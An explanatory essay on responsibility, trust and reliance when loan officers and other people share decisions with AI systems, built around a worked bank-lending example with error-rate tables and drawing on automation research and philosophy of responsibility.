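# Trust and responsibility when people and AI systems share decisions

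## Decision functions, trust and the kinds of responsibility

Organisations now divide many decisions between people and AI systems. Judges in several American states consult computed risk scores when sentencing, and clinicians treat patients on the advice of diagnostic software. One party gathers or weighs the facts, another chooses, and the machine may then carry out the choice. Engineers who study automation have long asked how to divide such work and how far people should trust the machines they work with. Philosophers and lawyers have asked who is responsible when the result is bad. Both groups face the practical problem that a person may officially be the decision-maker while a machine does most of the deciding.

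Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants. A model trained on past loans recommends approving or refusing each one, and a loan officer then decides. Of the applicants, 900 are ordinary cases and 100 are unusual, with incomes or histories that rarely occur in the bank's records. Half of each group is creditworthy, meaning that they would repay. The model judges 90% of the ordinary applicants and 60% of the unusual ones correctly. The officer, judging alone, is correct for 80% of each group. Their errors are symmetric (each is as likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant as to approve one who would not repay) and independent (the officer is no more likely to make a mistake when the model does).

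The model alone would make 130 mistakes on average, 90 on ordinary applicants and 40 on unusual ones. The officer alone would make 200, but only 20 of them on unusual applicants. The model is therefore more accurate overall but less accurate on unusual applicants. Fifty of the unusual applicants would repay, and the model recommends refusing 20 of them. One of the 20 is a freelance translator whose fees arrive irregularly from abroad. The officer followed the recommendation, and the bank refused her a loan she would have repaid.

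### Four functions

A decision can involve several acts, but asking who made it treats it as one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. These correspond roughly to stages in human thought, from sensing to responding, and each depends on the one before. A designer can set the degree of automation separately for each function.

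| Function | The officer does it | They share it | The machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The officer collects payslips and rings the employer | Software fetches the credit file and the officer interviews the applicant | Software assembles the whole file |
| Analysing it | The officer works out whether income covers the repayments | The model estimates the chance of repayment and the officer makes his own estimate | The model supplies the only estimate |
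| Choosing | The officer decides unaided | The model recommends and the officer accepts or overrides | The model's score settles the case |
| Acting | The officer writes the letter or releases the money | Software drafts the letter and the officer sends it | Software sends the letter or pays out |

The bank in the example shares the first three functions and automates the fourth, so the letter is sent as soon as the officer clicks. The bank could change the setting for any one function without changing the others, though doing so can disrupt them. For instance, if the bank stopped the interviews, the officer would learn about the translator only through the same software that feeds the model, and his errors would probably no longer be independent of the model's.

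According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automated acquisition and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when they are only 70% reliable, because the person still decides what to do with the result. When a machine proposes the decision itself, however, the person can only accept or reject it, so the benefit depends much more on whether they trust the machine to the right extent. The loan model is less than 70% reliable for unusual applicants, and the officer now spends much of his day judging its recommendations instead of judging borrowers himself.

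A chart of functions shows who does what, but not where someone could have acted differently or would have noticed the harm. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that designers also mark two kinds of point in a process: decision points, where a person or system has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where whoever acts identifies the consequences of that choice. The officer's screen, with its two buttons, is a decision point, but it is doubtful whether it is also a responsibility point. If the bank accepts a borrower who then defaults, somebody will hear about it, but if it refuses a good borrower such as the translator, its own records will never show that the loan would have been repaid.

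### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word "responsible", which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which means very little until we specify the sense of "responsible" and exactly what A is responsible for.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, regardless of how much influence its holder actually has. Catching the model's mistakes was part of the officer's job, so the translator's file fell within his role responsibility. Whether the bank had given him a reasonable job is a separate question. Porter and colleagues say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties.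 A bank that tells its officer to study every unusual file and also to clear the queue by five o'clock gives him conflicting duties, and perhaps a job he can't do with the support he has.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about. Porter and colleagues use what lawyers call the NESS test, which defines a cause as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model's recommendation, the officer's habit of following recommendations and the bank's rule that his click is final were each a cause of the translator's refusal, because the three together were enough to produce it and any two alone would not have been.

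That test gives only a yes or a no. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, treat causal responsibility as a quantity, the size of the person's actual contribution to the outcome. This quantity is more informative for shared decisions. An officer who accepts every recommendation unread is a cause of every refusal, but he contributes nothing to the outcome, because applicants would get the same decisions if the bank applied the recommendations automatically.

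Liability is a legal duty to pay or undergo punishment. Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. In common-law countries, the usual civil claim over a careless harm is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm within the scope of that duty. Some liability requires no fault in the party who pays. For example, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. The translator probably has no claim merely because the bank misjudged her, but if the officer broke a legal duty to her in the course of his work, the bank may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong.

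Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only providing information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get results. Publishing a description of the loan model would give the translator transparency, but accountability begins when an ombudsman can ask the bank why it refused her and the bank has to answer.

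A person is morally responsible for something if it is fitting to praise or blame him for it. The officer is morally responsible for the translator's refusal only if he had enough control over what he did and knew enough about it. Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral responsibility. An outcome is attributable to a person if he caused it voluntarily and could have foreseen it. He is "morally accountable" for it if he also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Bovens means something different by accountability, since a person can owe a forum an explanation without having done anything to deserve blame.

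In Porter and colleagues' scheme, causing an outcome is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, and a legal duty is also necessary for liability, but neither is sufficient, which people often forget. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it so strongly suggests blame. This advice seems to have a serious drawback, because investigators who may not speak of causes will have trouble preventing the next incident.

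### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but this does not establish that she deserves blame. Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted with an adequate degree of freedom. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that she was suitably aware of what she was doing.

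The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be responsible for an action: the action itself under a fitting description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. For consequences, most writers require only that the person could reasonably have foreseen them, not that the person actually did.

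Suppose the bank has told its officer that the model is right 87% of the time. That is true across all 1,000 applicants, but he cannot tell from it that two in every five refusals the model recommends for unusual applicants are mistaken, so his ignorance looks like a fair excuse. Judges have been in a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a 2016 investigation which found that American judges who used risk scores did not fully understand how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret.

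Now suppose that the bank had circulated the separate figures and the officer had deleted the memo unread. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith called an act like deleting the memo a "benighting act", one that causes a person's own later ignorance. Michael Zimmerman argued that if blame requires awareness, the officer is to blame for deleting the memo only if he knew that deleting it was wrong. If he did not know, he must be to blame for that ignorance through some earlier act, and the same question arises about that act. Taken to its conclusion, the argument threatens much of our ordinary practice of blaming people.

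In a more likely case, the officer read the memo in his first week but was not thinking of it when the translator's file came up. Philosophers who require a conscious belief at the moment of action must count him as ignorant. Others say a dormant belief is enough. Their view seems better, because on the stricter view an officer could protect himself from blame by taking care not to think about the memo.

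Control is no easier to establish. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome, so it matters how hard it was to choose otherwise. The officer could press "approve" against the model's advice, but if doing so required a form and a manager's signature and counted against him at his annual review, he had less control than the button alone would have given him.

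Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible even if he could not have done otherwise, so long as he acted for reasons of his own. If hidden software would have reversed any approval, and the officer, unaware of this, refused the translator because he disliked her accent, he would still seem blameworthy even though he could not have got her the loan. If Frankfurt is right, the officer's responsibility depends on whether he refused for his own reasons. An officer who follows the screen by habit has hardly any reasons about the translator, only a reason for deferring to the model.

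### Trust and reliance

An officer who defers to the model because he thinks well of it looks, from the outside, just like one who defers because he is tired. Research on automation separates the two cases by distinguishing trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that another party, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the model's output. Lee and See place an intention between the attitude and the behaviour, and circumstances may prevent a person from carrying it out. The officer's workload, his confidence in his own judgement and the effort of using the model all affect what he does. An officer with a long queue may follow a model he thinks is poor, while one who thinks highly of the model may check every file because his manager insists.

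Recent studies show that how much people rely on an AI system can differ from how much they trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed people's reliance on an AI system but not their trust in it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they used AI because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One student knew that it made mistakes but reported using it "way more than I probably should". A handful of interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show how reliance can grow without trust. Trust can also rest on poor grounds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

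Philosophers tend to use "trust" more strictly, for reliance plus some further element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's suggestion that people can be betrayed by someone they trust, but only disappointed by something they merely rely on, such as an alarm clock. By that standard the officer never trusted the model, though the translator may well have trusted the bank. Experiments with AI systems generally measure the attitude that Lee and See had in mind. The outcome of an application depends on reliance, since what the officer does determines which letter goes out.

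Suppose the bank hands the choice to the model and leaves the officer only the power to intervene. The task passes to the machine, but Porter and colleagues argue that the duties cannot be transferred, because an AI system is not a legal person and, since it cannot choose to act otherwise, is not a moral agent either. The officer's role may be described much as before while his causal share shrinks. Douer and Meyer give several possible reasons: he may lack the authority to act, the system may be too opaque for him to use the authority he has, or chance may leave his interventions with little effect on the results. He may also know less about each applicant, which can lead to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. An ombudsman can still demand an explanation from the bank, and some laws require a human overseer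 for systems of this kind. How does moving a function from a person to a machine change the duties of the role, the causal share, the blame, the liability, the obligation to answer, and the trust on which the person's part in the decision comes to depend?

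## Dividing a decision between a person and an AI system

### Comparing people with machines

The oldest way to divide work between people and machines is to ask which of them does each part better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors did this for air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air Navigation and Traffic Control System* (1951). They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Engineers concluded from the list that they should automate whatever machines did better and leave the rest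 to people.

By that rule, the bank should let the model decide the 900 ordinary applications and leave the 100 unusual ones to the officer, who judges those better. The expected number of mistakes is then 110, compared with 130 for the model alone and 200 for the officer alone. A designer who followed the list instead would have left the officer to estimate the chance of repayment, because reasoning from examples was listed as a human strength. But the model does this kind of reasoning when it learns from past loans. The 1951 report did include a warning that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

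Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the comparison itself. (The first half of their title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation transforms the work people still do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer cannot replace a person with a machine and expect everything else to stay the same. The officer's 80% comes from a job in which he judged every kind of applicant. Once the model takes the ordinary ones, he no longer sees the normal cases that help him recognise an odd one. Practice might improve his judgement of unusual files, or he might lose his sense of what is normal. If his accuracy on them fell to 60%, the new arrangement would produce 130 mistakes, and employing him would not improve the bank's accuracy.

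*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation. De Winter and Dodou object that advice to make people and machines cooperate does not tell a designer whether to automate a given function. They also show that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism, for instance by warning that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of his skill at flying by hand. Fitts himself judged the list more harshly, calling it "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Dekker and Woods seem right that the bank's figures may no longer hold after the change, but this is a reason to measure the officer's accuracy again after a few months rather than to stop comparing.

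The report's advice on monitoring has held up better than its list. Fitts and colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down, and asked engineers to consider having machines monitor people instead. The bank could do this by having the officer decide first and the model check his decision. Because their errors are independent, the two would disagree about 278 of the 1,000 applicants on average, and a colleague could review those files. In another 26 cases both would be wrong, and the check would miss the error. The officer would still judge every applicant, which should help him keep up his skills. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, make preserving skills an aim when dividing work between people and machines. They start with a thorough analysis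 of the task and try to leave people a psychologically meaningful role, so that they become neither complacent nor deskilled.

### Levels of automation

Fitts's rule assigns each function wholly to one party, but a machine can also take over part of a function. Parasuraman and colleagues, who separated the four functions, use a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level one the computer gives no help. At level two it offers a full set of options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level seven upwards it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level seven it always informs the person afterwards, at level eight it does so only on request, and at level nine only if its own program determines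 that it should. At level ten it ignores the person altogether.

The bank works at level five, so a file that the officer is too busy to open waits in the queue. A small change to the software would move the bank to level six, and then on a busy afternoon the translator would be refused without anyone having read her application.

Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can aim for high automation and high human control together, whereas a single scale suggests that every step up in automation takes control away from the person. For example, the bank's software could fetch and cross-check every document on its own while still letting the officer correct any entry and see how the estimate changes.

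The division can change during the work. De Winter and Dodou describe a system from 2008 that estimated a car driver's mental workload from his age, his speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages from the car's other devices accordingly. They doubt that such calculations would hold outside the laboratory. A lending system could instead divide the work by case, passing any file that looked unusual to the officer. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, recommends that AI systems defer complex or ambiguous decisions to human experts. It also lists inputs unlike the training data among these systems' weaknesses, so a system may fail to recognise the files it should hand over. If the bank's software spotted only 50 of the 100 unusual applicants, the model would decide the other 50 and get 20 wrong. The officer would get 10 of his 50 wrong, and the total would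 be 120 mistakes instead of 110.

Someone who takes over partway through a task also needs to know what has happened so far. The 1951 report made this point about air traffic controllers, who cannot decide intelligently in an emergency unless they understood the traffic shortly before it. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) adds that in teams of people and robots, low trust among team-mates may be a reason not to give a task to the most suitable member.

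### Mapping the work

Cognitive Work Analysis, which Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1986 and Kim Vicente later codified, starts with the purpose of the work, which a list of functions and their levels of automation does not show. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) sets out its five stages. The analyst first describes the work domain, meaning the purposes and constraints that apply no matter who does the work. The second stage covers the tasks and the decisions they require, and the third covers the different strategies for carrying them out. In the fourth stage, the analyst works out how people and machines may share the tasks, and in the fifth, the analyst identifies the competencies the workers need.

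The first stage produces a diagram with several levels. Baber and colleagues draw one for a simulated maze from which four software agents must escape. The top level is the purpose, solving the maze. The second holds the values by which to judge success, such as taking little time and collecting many tokens, which can conflict because a detour for a token takes time. The third holds general functions, such as moving through the maze or helping trapped team-mates. The fourth holds physical functions, meaning what an agent can do with an object, such as entering a gate. The fifth holds the objects themselves. Reading upwards from any item shows why it is there, and reading downwards shows how the team achieves it.

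The analyst then marks who may do what. In the maze, Baber and colleagues score each agent on four general functions, from 0 if it cannot perform the function to 3 if it can do so without help. The agent that collects tokens scores 9 in total, while the one that uses gates scores 5 and would be less flexible if the plan changed. The agents may also interpret the same thing differently. A red square is a token to the collector and a trap to others, so an agent may have to translate what it has seen before passing it on.

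Waterson and colleagues add their decision points and responsibility points to this kind of analysis. If a choice has no responsibility point after it, nobody follows up on its results.

Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, apply Cognitive Work Analysis to a road-maintenance team that includes an AI system. They conclude that the AI system operates at the level of physical and general functions, rather than among the physical objects as a tool would, and so influences the values of the whole system. For example, a maintenance schedule determines how far to prioritize quick repairs over smooth traffic. People therefore need new tasks. Highway engineers might have to work with the AI system and confirm its schedule, the traffic managers' role might extend to maintenance scheduling, and all of them might have to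 coordinate more. Dekker and Woods's work suggests such changes, but these are predictions from an analysis, and nobody has yet reported how a road crew fared under them.

The loan decision can go on the same kind of map.

| Level | In the loan decision | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lend to people who will repay | Managers set it |
| Values | Few defaults, few good applicants refused, quick answers | Managers rank them, and the model's cut-off score applies the ranking |
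| General functions | Learn the applicant's circumstances, estimate the chance of repayment, choose, tell the applicant, learn from the result | The officer and the software share the first three, and the software does the fourth; nobody does the fifth for refusals |
| Physical functions | Fetch the credit file, interview, compute the score, click, send the letter | The software fetches, computes and sends; the officer interviews and clicks |
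| Physical objects | Credit file, payslips, screen, letter | Both use them |

The second row includes a decision made before the officer clicks. Somebody chose the score below which the model recommends refusal, and that choice determined how many creditworthy applicants the bank will turn away to avoid one default. The model applies the same cutoff to all 1,000 applicants, and the officer may not know that anyone chose it.

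The fifth general function has no responsibility point for refusals, but the bank could create one by lending to a few of the refused applicants at random. The model recommends refusing about 50 of the unusual applicants, 20 of whom would repay. If the bank approved ten of the 50, on average four would repay and six would default. The six defaults would make this an expensive way to get information, but the bank would also learn that it was turning away good customers. Somebody would have to run the trial, read the results and pass them to the officer, so the loan model creates human tasks, as the road system does.

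### How often the machine consults a person

A person may have the right to act and still make no difference to the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify set-ups by how much the outcome can depend on the person. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. They assume that the designer cannot know the person's answers in advance, but not that the person is right or even consistent.

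They call a question from the program a "real query" if some answers lead to different sets of possible outputs than others. The power to stop the program with no output does not count. The number of real queries distinguishes three set-ups, each corresponding to a known kind of computation. Two of these kinds are reductions, which solve one problem by turning it into questions about another.

| Set-up | Real queries | Kind of computation | At the bank |
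|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function: the input alone fixes the output | The officer can only hold back the model's letter |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | Many-one reduction: the whole problem becomes a single question | The officer sees the recommendation and chooses approval or refusal |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit set in advance | Turing reduction: later questions may depend on earlier answers | The model puts questions about the applicant to the officer as it works |

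The bank's set-up is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the model might have asked the officer what could replace the translator's missing payslips. If he named her contracts, it might then have asked how long her clients had been sending her work. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interactions because the same person can help solve more problems when the program can consult him repeatedly. He also has more chances to notice that something is going wrong.

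You cannot tell which set-up an organisation has by counting the questions on a screen. Twenty yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance, are formally almost the same as one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (over a million) options, though no person could use such a list. A program may also display a question that looks important and then discard the answer. An inspector could discover this only by studying the whole computation, and Chiodo and colleagues concede that such proofs are hard.

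Even when a system does query a person, that person may not really make the decision. The German company SCHUFA supplied banks with scores for how likely people were to repay. The banks were formally free to decide, but they relied on the scores so heavily that the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the scoring was itself an automated decision. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, an endpoint action had reverted to trivial monitoring. The same happens at the bank if the officer accepts every recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that an involved interaction would have prevented this, because a lender cannot simply agree when a question has no yes-or-no answer. That seems too hopeful, since a tired officer can type "irregular income" for one applicant after another without thinking about any of them.

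### How the set-ups fail

Between 2020 and 2022 one of the paper's authors advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics. Developers repeatedly told the adviser that some problem would be human error, and so no fault of their technology. Chiodo and colleagues think "human error" lumps too much together, and they sort failures into five categories:

- The machine fails, for example by giving biased output or mishandling an unexpected input.
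- The workflow fails, because the person has too little power, time or support.
- The interface fails, because the output is incomplete or the person has had too little training to read it.
- The person fails, through tiredness, bias or lack of courage.
- Outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or a poor safety culture, make failure likely.

Each set-up is prone to different failures. Someone who can only stop a machine has little to do and easily becomes tired or too trusting. An endpoint action depends on one human judgement, so an unclear screen or time pressure can cause a mistake that no later check will catch. In an involved interaction, the person can catch more of the machine's mistakes, but roles become less clear and the person's own small biases can add up over many answers. Chiodo and colleagues support these links with reasoning and cases, and a count of real failures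 might change their conclusions.

One of their cases involves nearly every category. In March 2018 an Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The employee had done nothing for 19 minutes because nothing was needed. The software detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but its programmers had given it no category for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It spent 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left, which is about human reaction time. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the pedestrian. An attentive driver might have seen the danger unaided, but the warning came too late for anyone relying on it to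 act.

### Responsibility and explanation

Chiodo and colleagues see another advantage in repeated consultation. Each question shows a little of what the program is doing, so one large opaque computation becomes a chain of smaller ones with a readable exchange at each link. But they hold that a longer chain unavoidably makes it harder to tell which human answer or machine step led to a bad result, and so harder to assign responsibility. If the person only clicks once at the end, responsibility is easy to assign but the process remains opaque.

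Suppose the model asked the officer three questions about the translator and then refused her. If the bank had kept a log and a copy of the program, it could rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the result changed too. This works as long as the other questions stay the same. If a different first answer would have led to a different second question, the bank would have to know how the officer would have answered a question nobody asked him. Chiodo and colleagues have this branching in mind when they say that logs may not settle the matter. The difficulty is real, but its extent depends on how much the questions branch, which the designer can limit.

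A long exchange mainly obscures causal responsibility. The bank can still define the officer's role in advance, however long the exchange is. His moral responsibility may even become clearer, because an officer who has discussed the translator's contracts knows more about what he is doing than one who has seen only a score. When a decision takes a single click, it is easy to find the person who clicked, but he may be the wrong person to blame, as Chiodo and colleagues themselves insist when they warn against scapegoats. The claim about explanation is also weaker than it looks, since a question shows what information the program collects but not how it uses the answer.

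techUK (2026), a British technology trade association, treats accountability as a property that designers can build in, through clear decision rights, auditable evidence and control points that still work under stress. A trade association may be expected to have confidence in design. But a log that recorded each question, each answer and the name of whoever had the right to decide would help with explanation and accountability at once. Long exchanges do tend to blur causes, and the argument does not establish anything stronger than that.

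### Duty without the means to perform it

Safety researchers call it a responsibility-authority double bind when someone must answer for a result but lacks the authority to change it. A lack of information or time can leave a person in much the same position. The bank's officer is in such a bind if every override counts against him at his annual review, because he would neglect his duty by accepting a doubtful refusal.

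Authority is easier to examine when it is broken into particular actions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) ask who performs each activity and who may propose, approve, redirect or stop it. In some scientific teams of AI agents, for example, a "critic" can identify a flaw but has no authority to stop the work. They also separate formal authority from effective influence, because whoever selects the evidence can shape a decision without having the final say. A person's approval is meaningful only if he can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or refer it upwards. Otherwise his approval risks being a formality, and he may be held responsible for something he could not control. An officer who clicks to approve a recommendation has formal authority, but if his screen shows only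 a score, he cannot inspect the evidence.

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows how quickly such gaps add up, even with a simple alarm in place of an AI system. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm sent the word "fire" to an employee who was on his third day in the job and had no supervisor with him. The message did not give the fire's exact location. French alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, so the employee had to send a guard on a six-minute climb to check. The guard went to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade, but could not reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The employee had the duty to respond, but he had little information and apparently not enough authority, or confidence in his authority, to call the fire brigade himself.

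The officer's shortage of time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose he has 40 working hours for the 1,000 applications, or 2.4 minutes each. If he spends ten minutes on each of the 100 unusual files, he has about a minute and a half for each ordinary one. If the model decides the ordinary files and the software can pick out the unusual ones, he has 24 minutes for each unusual file. He would then have more control over the decisions he kept, because he would have time to call the translator and ask about her clients.

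Information is harder to supply. Chirgwin, in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, lists both cognitive overload and degraded decision authority among the risks of intelligent systems in high-risk industries, so a remedy for one may worsen the other. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* similarly argues that, when decisions remain uncertain however much people communicate, too much information can tire people until they hand both the work and their feelings of responsibility to an available machine. If the bank answered every complaint about its opaque model by adding another panel to the screen, the officer might read only the recommendation.

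## How trust changes who really decides

The bank's procedures assign the decision to the loan officer, whether he accepts every recommendation or ignores them all. Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a loan tool that decides for itself with one that only makes recommendations, and points out that a person with the authority to reject recommendations can still manage the risk of a bad decision. But the officer has to use that authority on the right applications, and whether he does depends a good deal on how much he trusts the tool.

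### What trust rests on

Much of the research on trust in machines adapts an account from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust depends partly on how ready you are to trust people in general, and partly on how you see the other party's ability (skill in the area concerned), benevolence (a wish to do you good, apart from any profit) and integrity (adherence to principles you accept). If an applicant thinks the officer is competent but suspects him of chasing a bonus, further proof of his competence would not remove that suspicion.

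Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff know what he will do, so they keep quiet. Cooperation does not prove trust either, since people also cooperate when they have no alternative or when somebody would punish them for refusing.

Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party that the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. Lee and See, writing about machines, give three grounds for trust that do not require a will. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Trust that rests on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. The officer who has heard only that the model is right 87% of the time knows about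 its performance but not its process or purpose. If he also knew that it was trained on past loans, he could expect it to have trouble with incomes that are rare in those loans, even before he saw it make a mistake.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while Lee and See define it as the attitude behind that willingness. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't. Engineers can make a system reliable, but people form their own impressions of it, often from thin evidence. Even explaining how a system works has had mixed effects on trust.

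Lee and See compare trust with a system's real capability in several ways. Calibration is the overall match between the two. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions and situations rather than to the whole system. An officer who expects the model to be right 87% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but if he trusts it equally on every file, he trusts it slightly too little on 900 applicants and far too much on the other 100.

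Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

### When the officer should defer

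The officer could adopt any of four simple rules.

| Rule | Correct on 900 ordinary files | Correct on 100 unusual files | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Never follow it | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Follow it only on ordinary files | 810 | 80 | 890 |
| Follow it only on unusual files | 720 | 60 | 780 |

The worst rule is for an officer to trust himself with familiar cases and turn to the model when a file puzzles him. A conscientious officer might well do this, and he would then do worse than if he had never looked at the model. Telling him to use the model "with caution" would not help, because he could be cautious about the wrong files.

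To reach 890 correct decisions, he must be able to recognise an unusual file and know how accurate both he and the model are on each kind. If he went by the overall averages, 87% for the model and 80% for himself, he would always defer and reach only 870. If he knew the model's accuracy but wrongly believed that he was right about 95% of ordinary applicants, he would keep those files and lose 90 correct decisions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes awareness of one's own capabilities in its account of calibrated trust, since the person delegating might do better to keep the task.

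He does not have to recognize unusual files perfectly to improve the result. Each unusual file that he identifies and decides himself adds 0.2 correct decisions on average, and each ordinary file that he mistakes for an unusual one subtracts 0.1. If he spotted only half of the unusual files and made no other mistake, he would reach 880 correct decisions. If he spotted them all but also mistook 200 ordinary files for unusual ones, he would be back at 870.

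The formal division under Fitts's rule also gives 890. Without any change in the procedures, an officer can produce that division himself if his trust is well founded, or undo it if his trust is badly founded.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Researchers usually judge reliance case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An experimenter can't observe either without knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the person's first decision and the advice agree, the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the system.

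The 278 files on which the officer and the model would disagree divide as follows.

| Who is right when they disagree | Ordinary files | Unusual files |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 162 | 12 |
| The officer | 72 | 32 |

Suppose the officer makes a first judgement and then follows the best of the four rules. He still gives up a correct judgement for wrong advice on 72 ordinary files and rejects correct advice on 12 unusual ones. By the case-by-case definitions, he has over-relied 72 times and under-relied 12 times, yet no rule based only on the kind of file would do better. If he could tell who was right in every disagreement, he would get 974 files right. A count of over-reliance therefore measures how far he falls short of perfect discernment, not whether he was careless.

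*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, a more specific failing, as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. If the officer had the translator's contracts on his desk, showing years of steady work, and refused her because the model recommended it, he showed automation bias. If he had no such evidence, he followed bad advice, but was perhaps reasonable to do so.

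*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found 10 that described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Other clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the systems at all.

Hiring officers who are sceptical of automation may not help catch more of its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but say that this needs further study.

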